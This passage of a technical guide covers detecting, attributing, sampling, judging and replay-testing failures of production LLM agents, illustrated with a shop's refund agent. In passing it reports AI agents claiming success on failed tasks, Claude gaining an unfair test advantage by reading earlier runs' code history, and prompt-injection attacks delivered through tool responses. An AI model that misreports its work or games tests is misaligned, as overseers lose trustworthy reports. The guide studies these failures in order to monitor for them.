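| TRAIL research tasks, location and category | 18.3% | 14.6% | 61.6% |
| TRAIL coding tasks, location and category | 5.0% | 1.4% | 63.8% |

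Most of the improvement came from the methods. A newer model that read the whole run in one pass scored only slightly above the original results on Who&When and slightly below them on TRAIL, where some traces were too long for it to read.

The gains on TRAIL are probably smaller than the table suggests. Madvil and colleagues work for Deepchecks, which sells evaluation software, and their score is the share of reported errors that match an annotated one. A method that reported ten errors and got six right would score 60% even if it missed fifty others. They also report a score for categories that penalises missed errors. The new method still clearly improved that score, from 0.43 to 0.55 on research tasks and from 0.50 to 0.70 on coding tasks.

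On Who&When, the advantage of Deng and colleagues' method over a single pass depends on how precise the answer has to be. With the same model, their method found the exact step almost three times as often. When answers within three steps counted as correct, it scored 71.7% against 68.5% for the single pass, and with one of the other two models the single pass scored higher. An engineer who will read the surrounding steps anyway may therefore gain little from the more elaborate method. Exact answers matter more when software uses the diagnosis automatically. In one such test, a system that writes reusable instructions for agents improved its accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 percentage points when given the diagnoses.

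Scores for finding the cause of a failure are still much lower on real failures than on artificial ones. *Who&When Pro* contains 12,326 failed runs, each made by replaying the start of a successful run exactly and then inserting one error. *ReCast* (2026) adds that the benchmark keeps only the errors that turned success into failure, so the cause of each failure is known. Deng and colleagues found the exact step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs.

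*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) provides a more direct comparison because it tests one method on both kinds of failure in the same system. The method checks whether each agent correctly used the information it received. It found the exact step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with an inserted error, but in only 31.0% (18 of 58) of those that failed naturally. Run length probably explains part of the difference. Accuracy on the runs with an inserted error fell to 56.1% when the agents took more than seven steps, and the runs that fail naturally are usually much longer. An inserted error also gives a run one clear cause of failure, whereas a natural failure may have several.

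Benchmark traces can also contain clues to the answer. Guo and colleagues found that in 636 of 811 Magentic-One runs in Who&When Pro, the orchestrator's progress record still contained the original instruction, so only the altered step didn't match it. They removed these records before testing because a method that could read them might score well by spotting the mismatch, without understanding the failure.

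*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested how well a step's position alone predicts which step caused a failure. On 143 TRAIL traces, always choosing the middle step was right 10% of the time for research tasks and 3% for coding tasks. A judge using the older GPT-4o, which saw each step's name, status and attributes, never found the exact step. Any company choosing an attribution tool should ask how it compares with position-based guesses, preferably on the company's own failed runs.

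At their current accuracy, these tools are useful for deciding which steps to read first. They identify the wrong step in about half of natural failures, so the shop shouldn't change its agent based on their output alone.

### Running the agent again to test a cause

All the methods above analyze a finished record, including those that define the decisive error by what would have happened if someone had corrected it. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that reading a record can't separate the cause of a failure from something that merely accompanied it. For example, in the MAST study, verification problems were also frequent in successful runs.

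Pakhomov and Nijkamp found a similar trap in their own analysis of attacks on agents. Of the successful attacks they examined, 84.9% had reached the agent through a response from an online service, but 84.6% of the test tasks delivered the attack that way. The high share is therefore not evidence that service responses are especially dangerous. After they adjusted for the type of attack and the behaviour it aimed at, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service responses as for local files, with a 95% interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so the data showed no clear difference.

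To test a cause, they propose restoring the agent to a point in the middle of the run, changing one thing in the history it sees, and letting it continue. They describe four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Possible test at the shop |
|---|---|
| Correct an earlier error | Replace a mistaken note that the kettle arrived broken |
| Present the same text as coming from a different source | Move the agent's own guess about the order into a tool result |
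| Replace text with neutral text of the same length | Swap a long, irrelevant policy for filler |
| Insert an error | Remove the lamp from the list of orders |

Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment in which researchers put the same wrong claims in a model's own earlier reasoning or in text attributed to a user, a tool or memory. The models openly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often when they seemed to come from elsewhere. If the refund agent has wrongly written that the customer means the kettle, it may be less likely to question that than if a tool had returned the same mistake.

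Suppose the engineer suspects that the agent chose the kettle because it came first in the list. She could restore the run to just before the second model call and continue it 100 times with the original list and 100 times with the lamp first. If the agent chose the kettle 30 times with the original list and 4 times with the reordered one, the order of the list contributed to the error. The runs with the original list are essential because a model can respond differently to the same input. A single correct refund with the lamp first would therefore be very weak evidence that the order mattered.

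The engineer also has to recreate the original conditions. The live order database now shows the kettle as refunded, so the test should use the recorded lookup result. The refund tool must be simulated, or each test run that repeats the error will issue another real refund.

A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a simulated environment in which tools sometimes failed at random, and used a fixed program in place of a model. Copies restored from the same saved state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had omitted the position in the sequence of random numbers that decided when a tool would fail. When the researchers also saved and restored that position, all 24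 matched the original.

Comparing restored copies with each other would therefore not have revealed the problem, and neither would checking the final results, which were the same in every case. The experiment didn't use a model, so it doesn't show whether such differences would change a real agent's behaviour. A company using another company's model through an API usually can't control the model's randomness, so it has to compare rates over many runs. Several research tools already restart agents from an intermediate point, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reported how closely the restored state matched the original.

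Running code can also help an automated judge. *Verifying the Verifiers* describes a judge for failed software tasks that could execute code, run tests and read error logs. Its best version had an agreement score of 0.833, close to the 0.929 among human experts, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. How much running code helped depended on the model, and weaker judges tended to attribute the agent's failures to the task.

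### Injecting faults on purpose

Fault injection breaks one part of a working system. The shop could make the lookup tool omit the lamp and see whether the agent asks about it or refunds the kettle. This tests what a fault can do, but to test what probably caused a particular failure, the shop would continue the failed run from a restored point. Researchers also inject faults to create training data in which the cause of each failure is known. *AgenTracer* created such data to train a small model that diagnoses failures.

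*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents llmmas-otel, a tool that combines fault injection with OpenTelemetry traces. A developer marks where agents exchange messages, call tools or call models. At those points, llmmas-otel can delay, drop or shorten a message, simulate a missing or slow tool, or return a malformed answer. The affected span stays in its usual place in the trace and gains attributes that identify the fault, so an engineer can compare normal and faulty runs step by step.

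The validation covers very little of this. Seyedghorban and colleagues tested only one-second delays, either before a model's answer or before a message between agents. They ran 30 programming tasks five times per setting on two systems: a small two-agent demonstration and ChatDev, in which several agents develop software together. They measured only how much longer the whole run took.

| System | Delay | Average extra time per second of delay | Median |
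|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | Before a model's answer | 1.05 s | 1.04 s |
| Demonstration | Before a message | 1.30 s | 1.39 s |
| ChatDev | Before a model's answer | 48.1 s | 13.9 s |
| ChatDev | Before a message | 59.2 s | 6.6 s |

Seyedghorban and colleagues interpret the ChatDev results as a small delay spreading through later steps. But a one-second pause doesn't change the text that any model reads, and ChatDev's runs can vary in length even without a fault. A few unusually long runs would also explain why the averages are so far above the medians. Comparing two sets of fault-free runs would show how much of the extra time is normal variation.

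The study doesn't test whether faults change the quality of the agents' work, or whether the traces help engineers find a cause faster. Engineers using its tool also have to compare normal and faulty runs themselves. A shop could use the tool to organise its own experiments, but its engineers would have to show that a lamp missing from the lookup result leads to a wrong refund.

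## Choosing and scoring live runs

The methods for finding a failure's cause start with a run already known to have failed. To find such runs among 200,000 a day and learn how common they are, the shop must decide which runs to score, who or what should score them, and how far to trust the scores.

### What a score covers

A score can apply to one step, to a whole run or to a conversation made up of several runs. LangChain's *LLM observability & monitoring* calls a step a "run", a run a "trace" and a conversation a "thread". Failure rates from different tools are comparable only if they are measured at the same level. If every run has five steps and 1% of runs contain one bad step, the failure rate is 1% by run and 0.2% by step.

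The level also determines which failures a score can detect. Splunk, a monitoring vendor, lists a check on tool spans for errors, a check on each model call for whether the agent chose the most suitable tool, and a check on the whole session for whether the user left satisfied. The wrong refund passes both step-level checks, and only a score for the whole run can catch it, by comparing the order number with the complaint. Some failures appear only across a conversation, such as making a customer explain the same problem on three different days.

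### Where scores come from

The shop has five possible sources of scores.

| Source | Delay | Cost | Main bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks, written as code | Under a second | Almost nothing per run, after a developer writes the check | Misses mistakes that are valid in form; can reject good runs that take an unexpected route |
| Later outcomes, such as a reversed refund | Days or weeks | Little, if identifiers connect the records | Counts only mistakes that somebody noticed |
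| User feedback | Seconds to days | Little | Comes from a minority of users and favours pleasing answers |
| Human review | Hours or days | Minutes of staff time per run | Reviewers disagree, and see only what the trace contains |
| Automated judge | Seconds | About a cent per run | Can mistake confident language for success |

Fixed checks are fast enough to run on every trace. The rule-based monitor in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) took a median of 7 microseconds per trace, compared with 3.6 seconds of model time. It caught calls that failed but missed wrong calls that were correctly formatted, like the one with the kettle's order number. When the researchers corrupted 374 tool calls while keeping their format valid, the relevant check fired on 3.2% of the traces, compared with 3.5% for the same tasks without corruption. Rules can also be too strict. *AgentRewardBench*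 (2025) found that rule-based scoring rejected many web-agent runs that experts considered successful. The shop would do better to use rules to flag risky runs for a closer look, such as any refund to a customer with several recent orders.

Later outcomes are strong evidence, but their delay distorts trends. If half of all complaints about wrong refunds arrive more than five days after the run, last week's runs will look better than last month's even if the agent hasn't improved. The shop should compare runs using only the complaints received within the same number of days after each run. It also needs a way to connect complaints to traces, and *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) recommends matching each user's report with the run it concerns. Ratings arrive sooner, but users may rate a run highly because of its fault, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o.

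If a person takes three minutes to review a run, reviewing 1% of the shop's runs would take 100 hours a day. An LLM judge that reads the 1,790-token conversation and 500 tokens of instructions, then writes 100 tokens, would cost about $0.0084 per run at the earlier illustrative prices. Judging every run would cost about $1,700 a day, half as much as running the agent. Pydantic, which makes tools for building and observing agents, suggests running cheap checks on every request and an expensive judge on 1%. The shop can attach a verdict from a person, a check or a judge to the trace with OpenTelemetry's evaluation-result event.

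### Guardrails

An online evaluation records a verdict on what the agent did, while a guardrail runs before an action and can stop it. If a scorer breaks in the evaluation software of Axiom, an observability vendor, the software records the error on the scorer's own span and the user's response is unaffected. A guardrail on refunds that breaks must either let every refund through or block them all, so the shop has to choose which in advance.

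The same error rates have different consequences in an evaluation and a guardrail. Suppose 4% of runs are bad, and a check catches 80% of them but also flags 5% of the good ones. On 200,000 runs a day, it raises 16,000 flags, of which 9,600 are false. In an evaluation, the false flags waste reviewers' time, but in a guardrail they hold up 9,600 customers whose refunds were correct. These errors would do less harm if the agent asked whether the customer meant the lamp or the kettle instead of refusing the payment.

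Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, tested three guardrails on agents serving simulated airline and retail customers from the benchmark tau2-bench. One checked the evidence before a database change, one asked the agent to correct a rejected change, and one stopped the run and handed it to a person. Without them, the agents made forbidden changes in 11.1% of episodes, and the guardrails did not significantly reduce that rate. In the episodes that Im traced, the guardrails rejected valid requests because the summary they were given left out the order's status and that the customer had proved her identity. Interrupting the agent improved safety in the earlier experiment by Wang, Pei and colleagues, but their detector was looking for faults that they had planted.

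A guardrail also prevents the shop from learning how a blocked refund would have turned out, so the shop should keep the blocked runs and have people review a sample of them.

### Head and tail sampling

With head sampling, the software decides at the start of a trace whether to keep it, usually from the trace identifier. If every program applies the same rule to the same identifier, the shop keeps 1% of traces and each one is complete. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes this method as easy to configure and efficient, but it can't favour runs that go wrong because the decision is made before anything has happened. Tail sampling waits until all or most of the spans have arrived and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace with an error or a refund above a certain amount.

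The same choice arises with scoring tools. Before a call begins, Pydantic's software determines whether to evaluate it, so its sampling rate can't be used to target an expensive judge at runs with unusual results.

Tail sampling takes more work to operate. The Collector has to hold spans in memory, and all the spans of a trace must reach the same Collector. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling* by default waits 30 seconds from a trace's first span and holds up to 50,000 traces in memory. The 6.2-second refund finishes well within that wait. If a refund waits 40 minutes for a manager, the Collector will decide whether to keep the trace before the payment happens. The shop could extend the wait to an hour and hold about 8,300 traces, but a three-day wait would require holding 600,000, which is above the default limit. OpenTelemetry's *Tail Sampling Processor* counts the traces it drops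 before the wait ends and measures how late spans arrive after a decision, which helps a team notice when its wait or memory limit is too small.

Neither method can take into account a complaint that arrives a week later. To use such complaints, the shop would have to keep every trace for a while and choose among them later. This may be practical, since the shop starts only about 2.3 runs a second. OpenTelemetry suggests considering sampling at 1,000 or more traces a second, and says it may be inappropriate at tens of small traces a second or fewer. The shop's main reasons to sample are the cost of scoring and its customers' privacy. The arithmetic below applies equally to choosing which stored runs to score.

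Uniform sampling often misses rare failures. If an agent handles 200,000 runs a day and fails once in 10,000, it fails about 20 times a day, and a 1% sample has about an 82% chance (0.99^20) of missing all 20 failures. Over 30 days the sample would contain about six failures, but a reviewer or judge would still have to recognise them among 60,000 runs. As with a pre-release test that finds no failures, a day's sample without failures only puts an upper bound on the failure rate.

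### Weighting an uneven sample

The shop can sample more heavily where it expects trouble and still estimate the overall rate, as long as it knows each run's chance of selection. Suppose its rules flag 1,000 of the day's runs. It keeps all of these and a random 1% of the rest, and people review every run it keeps.

| | Runs that day | Chance of selection | Kept | Bad | Weight | Estimated bad runs |
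|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 300 | 1 | 300 |
| Others | 199,000 | 1% | 1,990 | 20 | 100 | 2,000 |
| Total | 200,000 | | 2,990 | 320 | | 2,300 |

The raw share of bad runs is 320 / 2,990, or 10.7%. This is far too high because the sample contains every flagged run but few of the others. Inverse-probability weighting corrects this by weighting each run by 1 divided by its chance of selection, so a run kept with a 1% chance counts as 100 runs. The weighted estimate is 2,300 / 200,000, or 1.15%.

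In the weighted figures, a flagged run is about 30 times as likely to be bad as an unflagged one. But the rules flag only 13% of bad runs, so a team that reviewed only flagged runs would miss most of its failures.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the 20 bad runs in the random sample. A 95% interval for a count of 20 is about 12 to 31, which puts the overall rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.7%. The shop needs a larger random sample to narrow that range. Weighting also can't correct for runs that had no chance of being selected. If the shop never keeps conversations shorter than three messages, it can't use weighting to estimate their failure rate.

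Analysts need to know each run's weight. OpenTelemetry's *TraceState Handling* calls this weight the adjusted count, and programs can calculate it from a threshold carried in the `tracestate` header. For example, `th:c` means a 25% chance of selection and therefore a weight of 4. This specification is still in Development. When several sampling rules apply to one trace, the weight depends on their combined effect, and the Collector's tail sampler has an early-stage option to record it. Teams that don't use this option should store the chance of selection themselves.

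### How accurate judges are on agent runs

The shop can't afford to have people review 3,000 runs a day, so it will probably use an automated judge for most of them. In published results on agent runs, agreement between such judges and people ranges from close to little better than chance.

*SkillForgeBench* (2026) reports one of the best results. Its judge, GPT-5.5 with a high reasoning setting, agreed with people on 96% of 941 decisions about runs of a single agent model. Each decision concerned one item in a marking scheme, which is easier to judge than whether a whole run succeeded. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports a top accuracy of 90.9% on 931 runs by agents operating phones. Its annotators agreed with each other 88.4% of the time before discussing disagreements, so even the reference labels were partly a matter of judgement.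 The type of error depended on the model used as the judge, with one tending to reject good runs and another to accept bad ones.

A judge can pass the same number of runs as people do and still be wrong about individual runs. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), people and the judge each passed 29 of 245 runs, but only 22 runs passed both reviews. The judge rejected seven successes and passed seven failures.

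Judges are less accurate when success depends on a database they can't see. Im scored 2,160 episodes both with a judge that read the conversation and with the benchmark's own check of the final database. The judge gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time when run twice, but agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of episodes, so consistency doesn't show that a judge is accurate. People labelled 120 episodes and found a forbidden change in 11, of which the judge passed at least ten. A stronger judge passed six. When given the policy document, the stronger judge caught all 11 but also failed most of the correct episodes.

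A simple rule caught all 11 without a model, by checking whether a change occurred in a task that called for none. But the rule relies on the benchmark's expected answer, and a live service has none. The rule would also pass the kettle refund, because the customer was owed a refund and the agent issued one.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that report success when the task has failed, for example by announcing a refund that doesn't exist. It compared detection methods by AUROC, the probability that a method ranks a random bad run above a random good one. Random guessing scores 0.5. None of the five judge models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, exceeded 0.65 with any of several prompts. The judges tended to treat confident closing messages as evidence of success, though current models may do better. A small classifier based on word patterns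 scored about 0.83 on tasks it hadn't seen. Moving it between airline and retail customers lowered its score to 0.69, but 50 to 100 labelled examples of each kind recovered most of the loss.

Advani also reports that when each method flagged 10% of runs, the classifier found 72% of these false successes and the best judge found 13%. That comparison puts the judge at a disadvantage. The published precision and recall figures imply that false successes made up about 7% of the classifier's runs but nearly half of the judge's. Even a perfect method that flagged 10% of the judge's runs could have found only about 21% of the false successes in them. The AUROC scores don't depend on the share of false successes, so they are better evidence of the classifier's advantage.

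*AgentJudgeBench* (Verma, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested six judges on scoring planned sequences of tool calls. On hard requests without a reference answer, all six reached between 77% and 82% alignment with a programmed scorer, regardless of model size. The scorer compares argument names but not values, so a refund with the wrong order number would count as perfect. The benchmark therefore offers little guidance on how well a judge would catch the shop's error.

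These results are a reason to give the judge the order list and the payment record, and to ask it a narrow question, such as whether the refunded item matches the complaint. Neither is certain to help, so the shop has to test its judge on its own runs. In Verma and colleagues' tests, detailed marking instructions improved alignment by up to 6.5 percentage points for one pair of models, but helped another pair less and made it worse on hard requests. Advani's best judge did no better when given the full task specification.

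### Correcting for the judge's errors

Two numbers describe a judge that sorts runs into good and bad. Sensitivity is the share of bad runs that it flags, and specificity is the share of good runs that it passes. If r is the true share of bad runs, then:

flagged share = sensitivity × r + (1 − specificity) × (1 − r)

Solving for r gives the correction:

true rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

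If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 and flags 8% of runs, the true rate is (0.08 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 / 0.75, or 4%. The judge correctly flags 0.80 × 4% = 3.2% of all runs and wrongly flags 0.05 × 96% = 4.8%, so 60% of its flags are false. The correction fixes the overall rate but doesn't identify which flags are false.

The problem is worse when failures are rarer. If this judge had scored the weighted sample above, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 good runs in the random part, each standing for 100 others. The estimated failure rate would have been nearly 6% instead of 1.15%.

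*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this correction, which comes from medical screening, and gives a confidence interval for the corrected result. The interval accounts for uncertainty in the judged sample and in the sensitivity and specificity, which the shop has to estimate from runs that people have also labelled. The table applies the paper's formula to 2,000 judged runs with the figures above.

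| Runs labelled by people | 95% interval for the true rate |
|---|---|
| 100 good, 100 bad | 0% to 9% |
| 170 good, 30 bad | 0% to 8% |
| 1,700 good, 300 bad | 2% to 6% |

Labelling more good runs than bad ones helps because most runs are good, so a small error in specificity has a large effect. But even the better split of 200 labels can't distinguish a rate of 4% from zero. If people instead labelled 200 randomly chosen runs and ignored the judge, finding eight bad ones would give an interval of about 2% to 8%. On a small budget, the shop would estimate the overall rate better without this correction. The judge is still useful for finding individual bad runs and for covering far more runs than people can read.

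Lee and colleagues reached a similar conclusion for seven judges on a benchmark of human preferences between chatbot answers, where estimates from human labels alone varied less than those from a corrected judge. On an easier benchmark, the corrected judge's estimates varied less.

### Collecting the labels

The shop should label some of the runs that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. Labels from flagged runs show how often a flag is right, but they can't be used alone to estimate the judge's sensitivity because they include none of the bad runs it missed. Suppose the judge flags 160 of 2,000 runs and people confirm that 64 are bad. They also read a random 184 of the 1,840 runs it passed, so each stands for ten. If they find one bad run, the estimated sensitivity is 64 / 74, or 86%. If they find two, it is 64 / 84, or 76%, so one reviewer's decision about one run can change the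 estimate by ten points.

The correction also becomes unstable when the judge is weak, because the formula divides by Youden's J, the judge's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1. An error of one percentage point in the flagged share becomes 1.3 points when J is 0.75 and 10 points when J is 0.1. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends reporting J with its confidence interval. An alternative, PPI++, uses the judge's scores to adjust an estimate from human labels, and gives the scores less weight when they are less informative. It performed better in Fiedler's simulations.

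A calibration can stop being valid when the agent changes. Fiedler had the same judge mark two models' answers to biology questions, and the judge's J was 0.18 for one model and 0.53 for the other. Reusing one model's calibration for the other can reverse a comparison between them, which matters for a team comparing two versions of its agent on live traffic. In *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026), a monitor calibrated on one model dropped to an AUROC of 0.527 on another, and reached 0.885 after recalibration.

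Changes among users can have the same effect. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays valid when the share of bad runs changes, as long as the judge's error rates on good and bad runs stay the same. Suppose the shop's judge catches 95% of wrong amounts but only 50% of wrong items. If two-thirds of the bad runs are wrong amounts, its sensitivity is 80%. If two-thirds are wrong items after a sale, its sensitivity falls to 65%. If the true failure rate is then 6%, the old calibration will give an estimate of 4.8%.

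### Setting an alert

Drift detection looks for changes too large or too long-lasting to be chance. If the judge scores 2,000 runs a day and normally flags 8%, the daily figure has a standard deviation of about 0.6 percentage points. An alarm set at two standard deviations above normal, or 9.2%, would go off by chance about eight times a year. At three, or 9.8%, it would go off by chance about once every two years. But a team that watches 50 separate measures at the stricter threshold should still expect about 25 false alarms a year.

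The stricter threshold is slow to detect real problems. A flagged share of 9.8% corresponds to a true failure rate of 6.4%, so the agent could make well over 4,000 extra mistakes a day before the alarm became likely to sound on any given day. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, detects smaller lasting changes. Each day, the shop takes the flagged share, subtracts 8% and an allowance of half a standard deviation, and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches five standard deviations. If the true failure rate rises from 4% to 5%, the CUSUM detects the change in about a week on average, compared with about three weeks for the daily threshold, and causes no more false alarms.

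An average can also hide a decline that affects one kind of request. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) simulated a mild drop in quality within a single topic. A monitor that tracked each topic separately detected the drop, but one that pooled all the topics never did.

Some alerts don't need a judge, such as those *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* suggests for unusual sequences of tool calls and repeated failed steps. Monitoring users' requests is harder because, as Pandey notes, standard drift tests are designed for structured inputs and numerical outputs. One solution is to convert each request into a few fields, such as its topic and the number of orders involved, and test those fields for drift. *Privacy-Preserving Data Drift Detection and Recovery for Large-Scale LLM Applications* (2026) describes a system of this kind that works without the raw text, in a service with hundreds of millions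 of users.

### Whether the agent, the users or the judge changed

The flagged share can rise even when the agent hasn't got worse. The shop can narrow down the cause by checking what else has changed.

| What changed | What stayed the same | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's scores on a fixed set of old runs | The old runs and their human labels | A new judge model or prompt |
| The mix of requests | The failure rate for each kind of request | Different users or needs |
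| The failure rate for a given kind of request | The judge's scores on the fixed set, and its agreement with people on new runs | A change in the agent, its tools or its data |
| The judge's agreement with people on new runs | Its scores on the fixed set | New cases that the judge handles badly |

To separate a change in users from a change in the agent, the shop can recalculate the failure rate using last month's mix of requests. Suppose the agent fails 2% of customers with one recent order and 12% of those with several. When 20% of customers have several, the overall rate is 4%. If a sale raises that share to 40%, the rate rises to 6%, although the agent is no worse with either group. Applying the old mix to the new group rates still gives 4%. The shop may still want to fix the extra mistakes, but undoing last week's prompt change won't reduce them.

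Li's method for detecting a changed judge has the current judge repeatedly re-score a fixed set of human-labeled items, called anchors. Changes in the product can't affect these items. For each type of score, the monitor keeps a number that starts at 1 and multiplies it by a factor after each new score. The factor is chosen so that the number isn't expected to grow unless the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the chance that the number ever reaches 100 is at most 1 in 100, however often the team checks it.

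Ordinary statistical tests lack this protection. When Li ran a standard test at the 5% level after every new score, the test raised a false alarm on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

Li tested the method on two collections of human-rated text. With 200 anchors and one re-scored for every five new items, it detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge in 60 of 60 simulations on one collection and 50 of 60 on the other, typically after about 500 items. With 50 anchors and one re-scored for every 20 items, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 simulations on each collection. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse. The method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 10 of 120 simulations on one collection and in none on the other. The texts were single answers and summaries, so the method's performance on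 agent runs is unknown. If the judge and the product change together, the method reports only the judge's change, and the team has to recalibrate before it can assess the product.

Anchors also can't show when an unchanged judge's scores for current cases have stopped matching people's; only new human labels can. *PromptOps* (2026) calls this loss of agreement "judge drift", and it can follow a change in users or in the company's policies. If the shop starts selling furniture, the judge may wrongly score complaints about missing parts while its scores for old kettle refunds stay the same.

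*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a live system that collects such labels. Each week, people review about 300 texts that the judge passed, sent for revision or rejected, with newer texts more likely to be selected. If the judge's rate of agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations below a typical reviewer's, the team adjusts the judge using the enlarged set of labels. A person approves the new instructions before they go live, and the team keeps the old ones so it can switch back. If the shop adopted a similar routine, reading 300 runs once at three minutes each would take its reviewers 15 hours a week, and a majority vote would require several readings of each run.

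## Using production records to test the next version

Once reviewers confirm that a live run failed, the team can turn the run's record into a regression test, which checks that later versions of the agent don't repeat the mistake. The team can also replay a large sample of ordinary runs with a new model or prompt to estimate how often the new version will fail. Both uses require recreating the original conditions, which is difficult because agents act on systems that keep changing.

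### Turning the wrong refund into a test

Anthropic suggests starting with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. If the agent makes the same mistake 200 times a day, the shop needs one test for it and perhaps a few variants, not 200. For the broken lamp, an engineer would take five steps:

1. Select the run. A person confirms that the agent refunded the wrong order, and the trace shows that the lookup returned both orders.
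2. Remove personal data. The engineer replaces names, addresses and order numbers with invented ones, consistently across the whole run. The customer's wording and the order of the list stay the same, since either may have contributed to the mistake.
3. Rebuild the state that the tools saw. A test database holds both orders as they stood before the refund.
4. Define the correct outcome. The payment record must show a refund for the lamp and none for the kettle. If the agent asks which item broke, a scripted customer answers that it was the lamp.
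5. Run the old version and check that it fails.

The fourth step checks only the final state, as Anthropic advises, so that the test doesn't reject a good run for taking an unexpected route. Anthropic also recommends a reference solution, a known correct answer that passes every check. If the reference solution passes and the old version fails, the test can distinguish a correct refund from an incorrect one.

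The old version may not fail on the first try. When OpenAI replayed incidents involving its long-running model, it noted that randomness and imperfect reconstruction might keep the model from repeating the same bad action. If the old refund agent picks the kettle 30% of the time, a single try will usually pass, but 20 tries will almost certainly include a failure. If the new version passes all 20, the shop can conclude only that its failure rate on this request is probably below 14%. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 tries without a failure, which would cost the shop about $5 at the earlier illustrative prices.

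Each try needs a fresh copy of the database, or the agent would find the lamp already refunded on the second try. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage in some tests by reading the code history left by earlier tries.

An Anthropic training course recommends that the team handling each production incident write a permanent test for it. In the course's example, an insurer uses a coding agent, and the test restores the code to its state before a past task but uses the agent's new instructions. To shorten the instructions, someone deletes a seemingly redundant line that prohibits logging whole responses. The agent then logs a free-text field containing a customer's phone number. The insurer's privacy script misses this because nobody had marked the field as personal, but the test fails and blocks the change.

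### When recorded answers run out

The simplest replay returns the recorded answer at every step, but this never runs the part the engineer changed. In *Chronicle*, Chawla and Koul (2026) present a tool that returns recorded answers for some steps and runs the others live with new code. They tested it on six invented incidents. In one, an agent had used an order number as the refund amount. The test replayed the model's faulty request from the record and ran the repaired refund tool live, which capped the payment.

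In all six cases, this kind of test failed the faulty code and passed both the repair and harmless edits. Tests that replayed every step also failed the repaired code, because they kept returning the recorded bad result. Chawla and Koul then altered the repaired tools in 192 small ways, and their tests detected 51. None of the 141 they missed let the recorded unsafe action through, and 110 of those could not have been detected by any test made from these recordings, because each recording covers only one input. Each agent had three steps and used a fixed program in place of a model, so the results show that the mechanism works but not how well it would work on real agents.

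This approach can test a repair to the refund tool but not a new prompt or model, because the faulty request is replayed from the record. Testing a new prompt or model requires running the model live, and it may then make calls that the old version never made. For example, the new version might check the lamp's delivery record before refunding it, but the old run contains no response to that call. If the agent then correctly refunds the lamp, the only recorded confirmation is for the kettle. Chronicle stops with an error if a replayed step occurs more or fewer times than in the record, which at least prevents a misleading pass.

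*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes giving a new model the tool results from an old run and comparing the two models' conclusions step by step. This is most useful for agents that investigate problems without changing anything, provided the new model asks for roughly the same information. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for agent runs, points out that hosted models change, so even then the comparison isn't an exact replay.

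### Recorded, simulated and sandboxed tools

Instead of using recorded answers, the shop can have a language model simulate the tool by writing a plausible reply to any call, or it can run the tool's real code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with its own test data.

| Tools | Main advantage | Main weakness | Best use at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded | Cheap, and the answers are real | No answer to a new call | Testing a repair to the refund tool |
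| Simulated | Can answer any call | May lose track of what has changed | Replaying many varied runs |
| Sandboxed | The real code updates the data correctly | Takes work to build and keep current | Testing whether the right order gets the refund |

Simulated tools are least reliable when a call changes data, as the calls in the refund test do. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models a tool's code, the data before a call and the call itself, and asked for the reply and the resulting data. The models got the data right 99–100% of the time when the call changed nothing, but only 10–23% of the time when it changed something. With five changes, no model exceeded 4%. A refund could easily make five, for example to the order's status, the payment record, the customer's balance, the stock count and the audit log.

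The replies often looked correct even when the data was wrong. When a case involved at least three changes and the data was wrong, four of the models still gave exactly the right reply 50–64% of the time. An agent in such a test would see "refund issued" while the simulated database still showed no refund for the lamp. The figures probably overstate the problem for a shop, because Liu and colleagues required an exact match, including timestamps that no model could predict. They also ran the models without extended reasoning for these results.

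Simulated tools do better when the test only checks whether a task succeeded overall. In *Gecko* (2026), an automated judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, and it recognised 87.5% of failures in both cases. *MCP-Persona* (2026) reports that tools simulated from observed behaviour matched the real ones far better than tools simulated from documentation alone, which tended to return generic error messages. The shop's traces can supply such observations.

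A sandbox is the best choice for the refund test because the shop owns the order database and its code. The main drawback of a sandbox is the manual work needed to build reliable tools and environments, which *Towards General Agentic Intelligence via Environment Scaling* (2025) identifies as an obstacle to using them at scale. The shop doesn't control the payment provider, so it would need the provider's test service or a simple substitute that records each requested refund.

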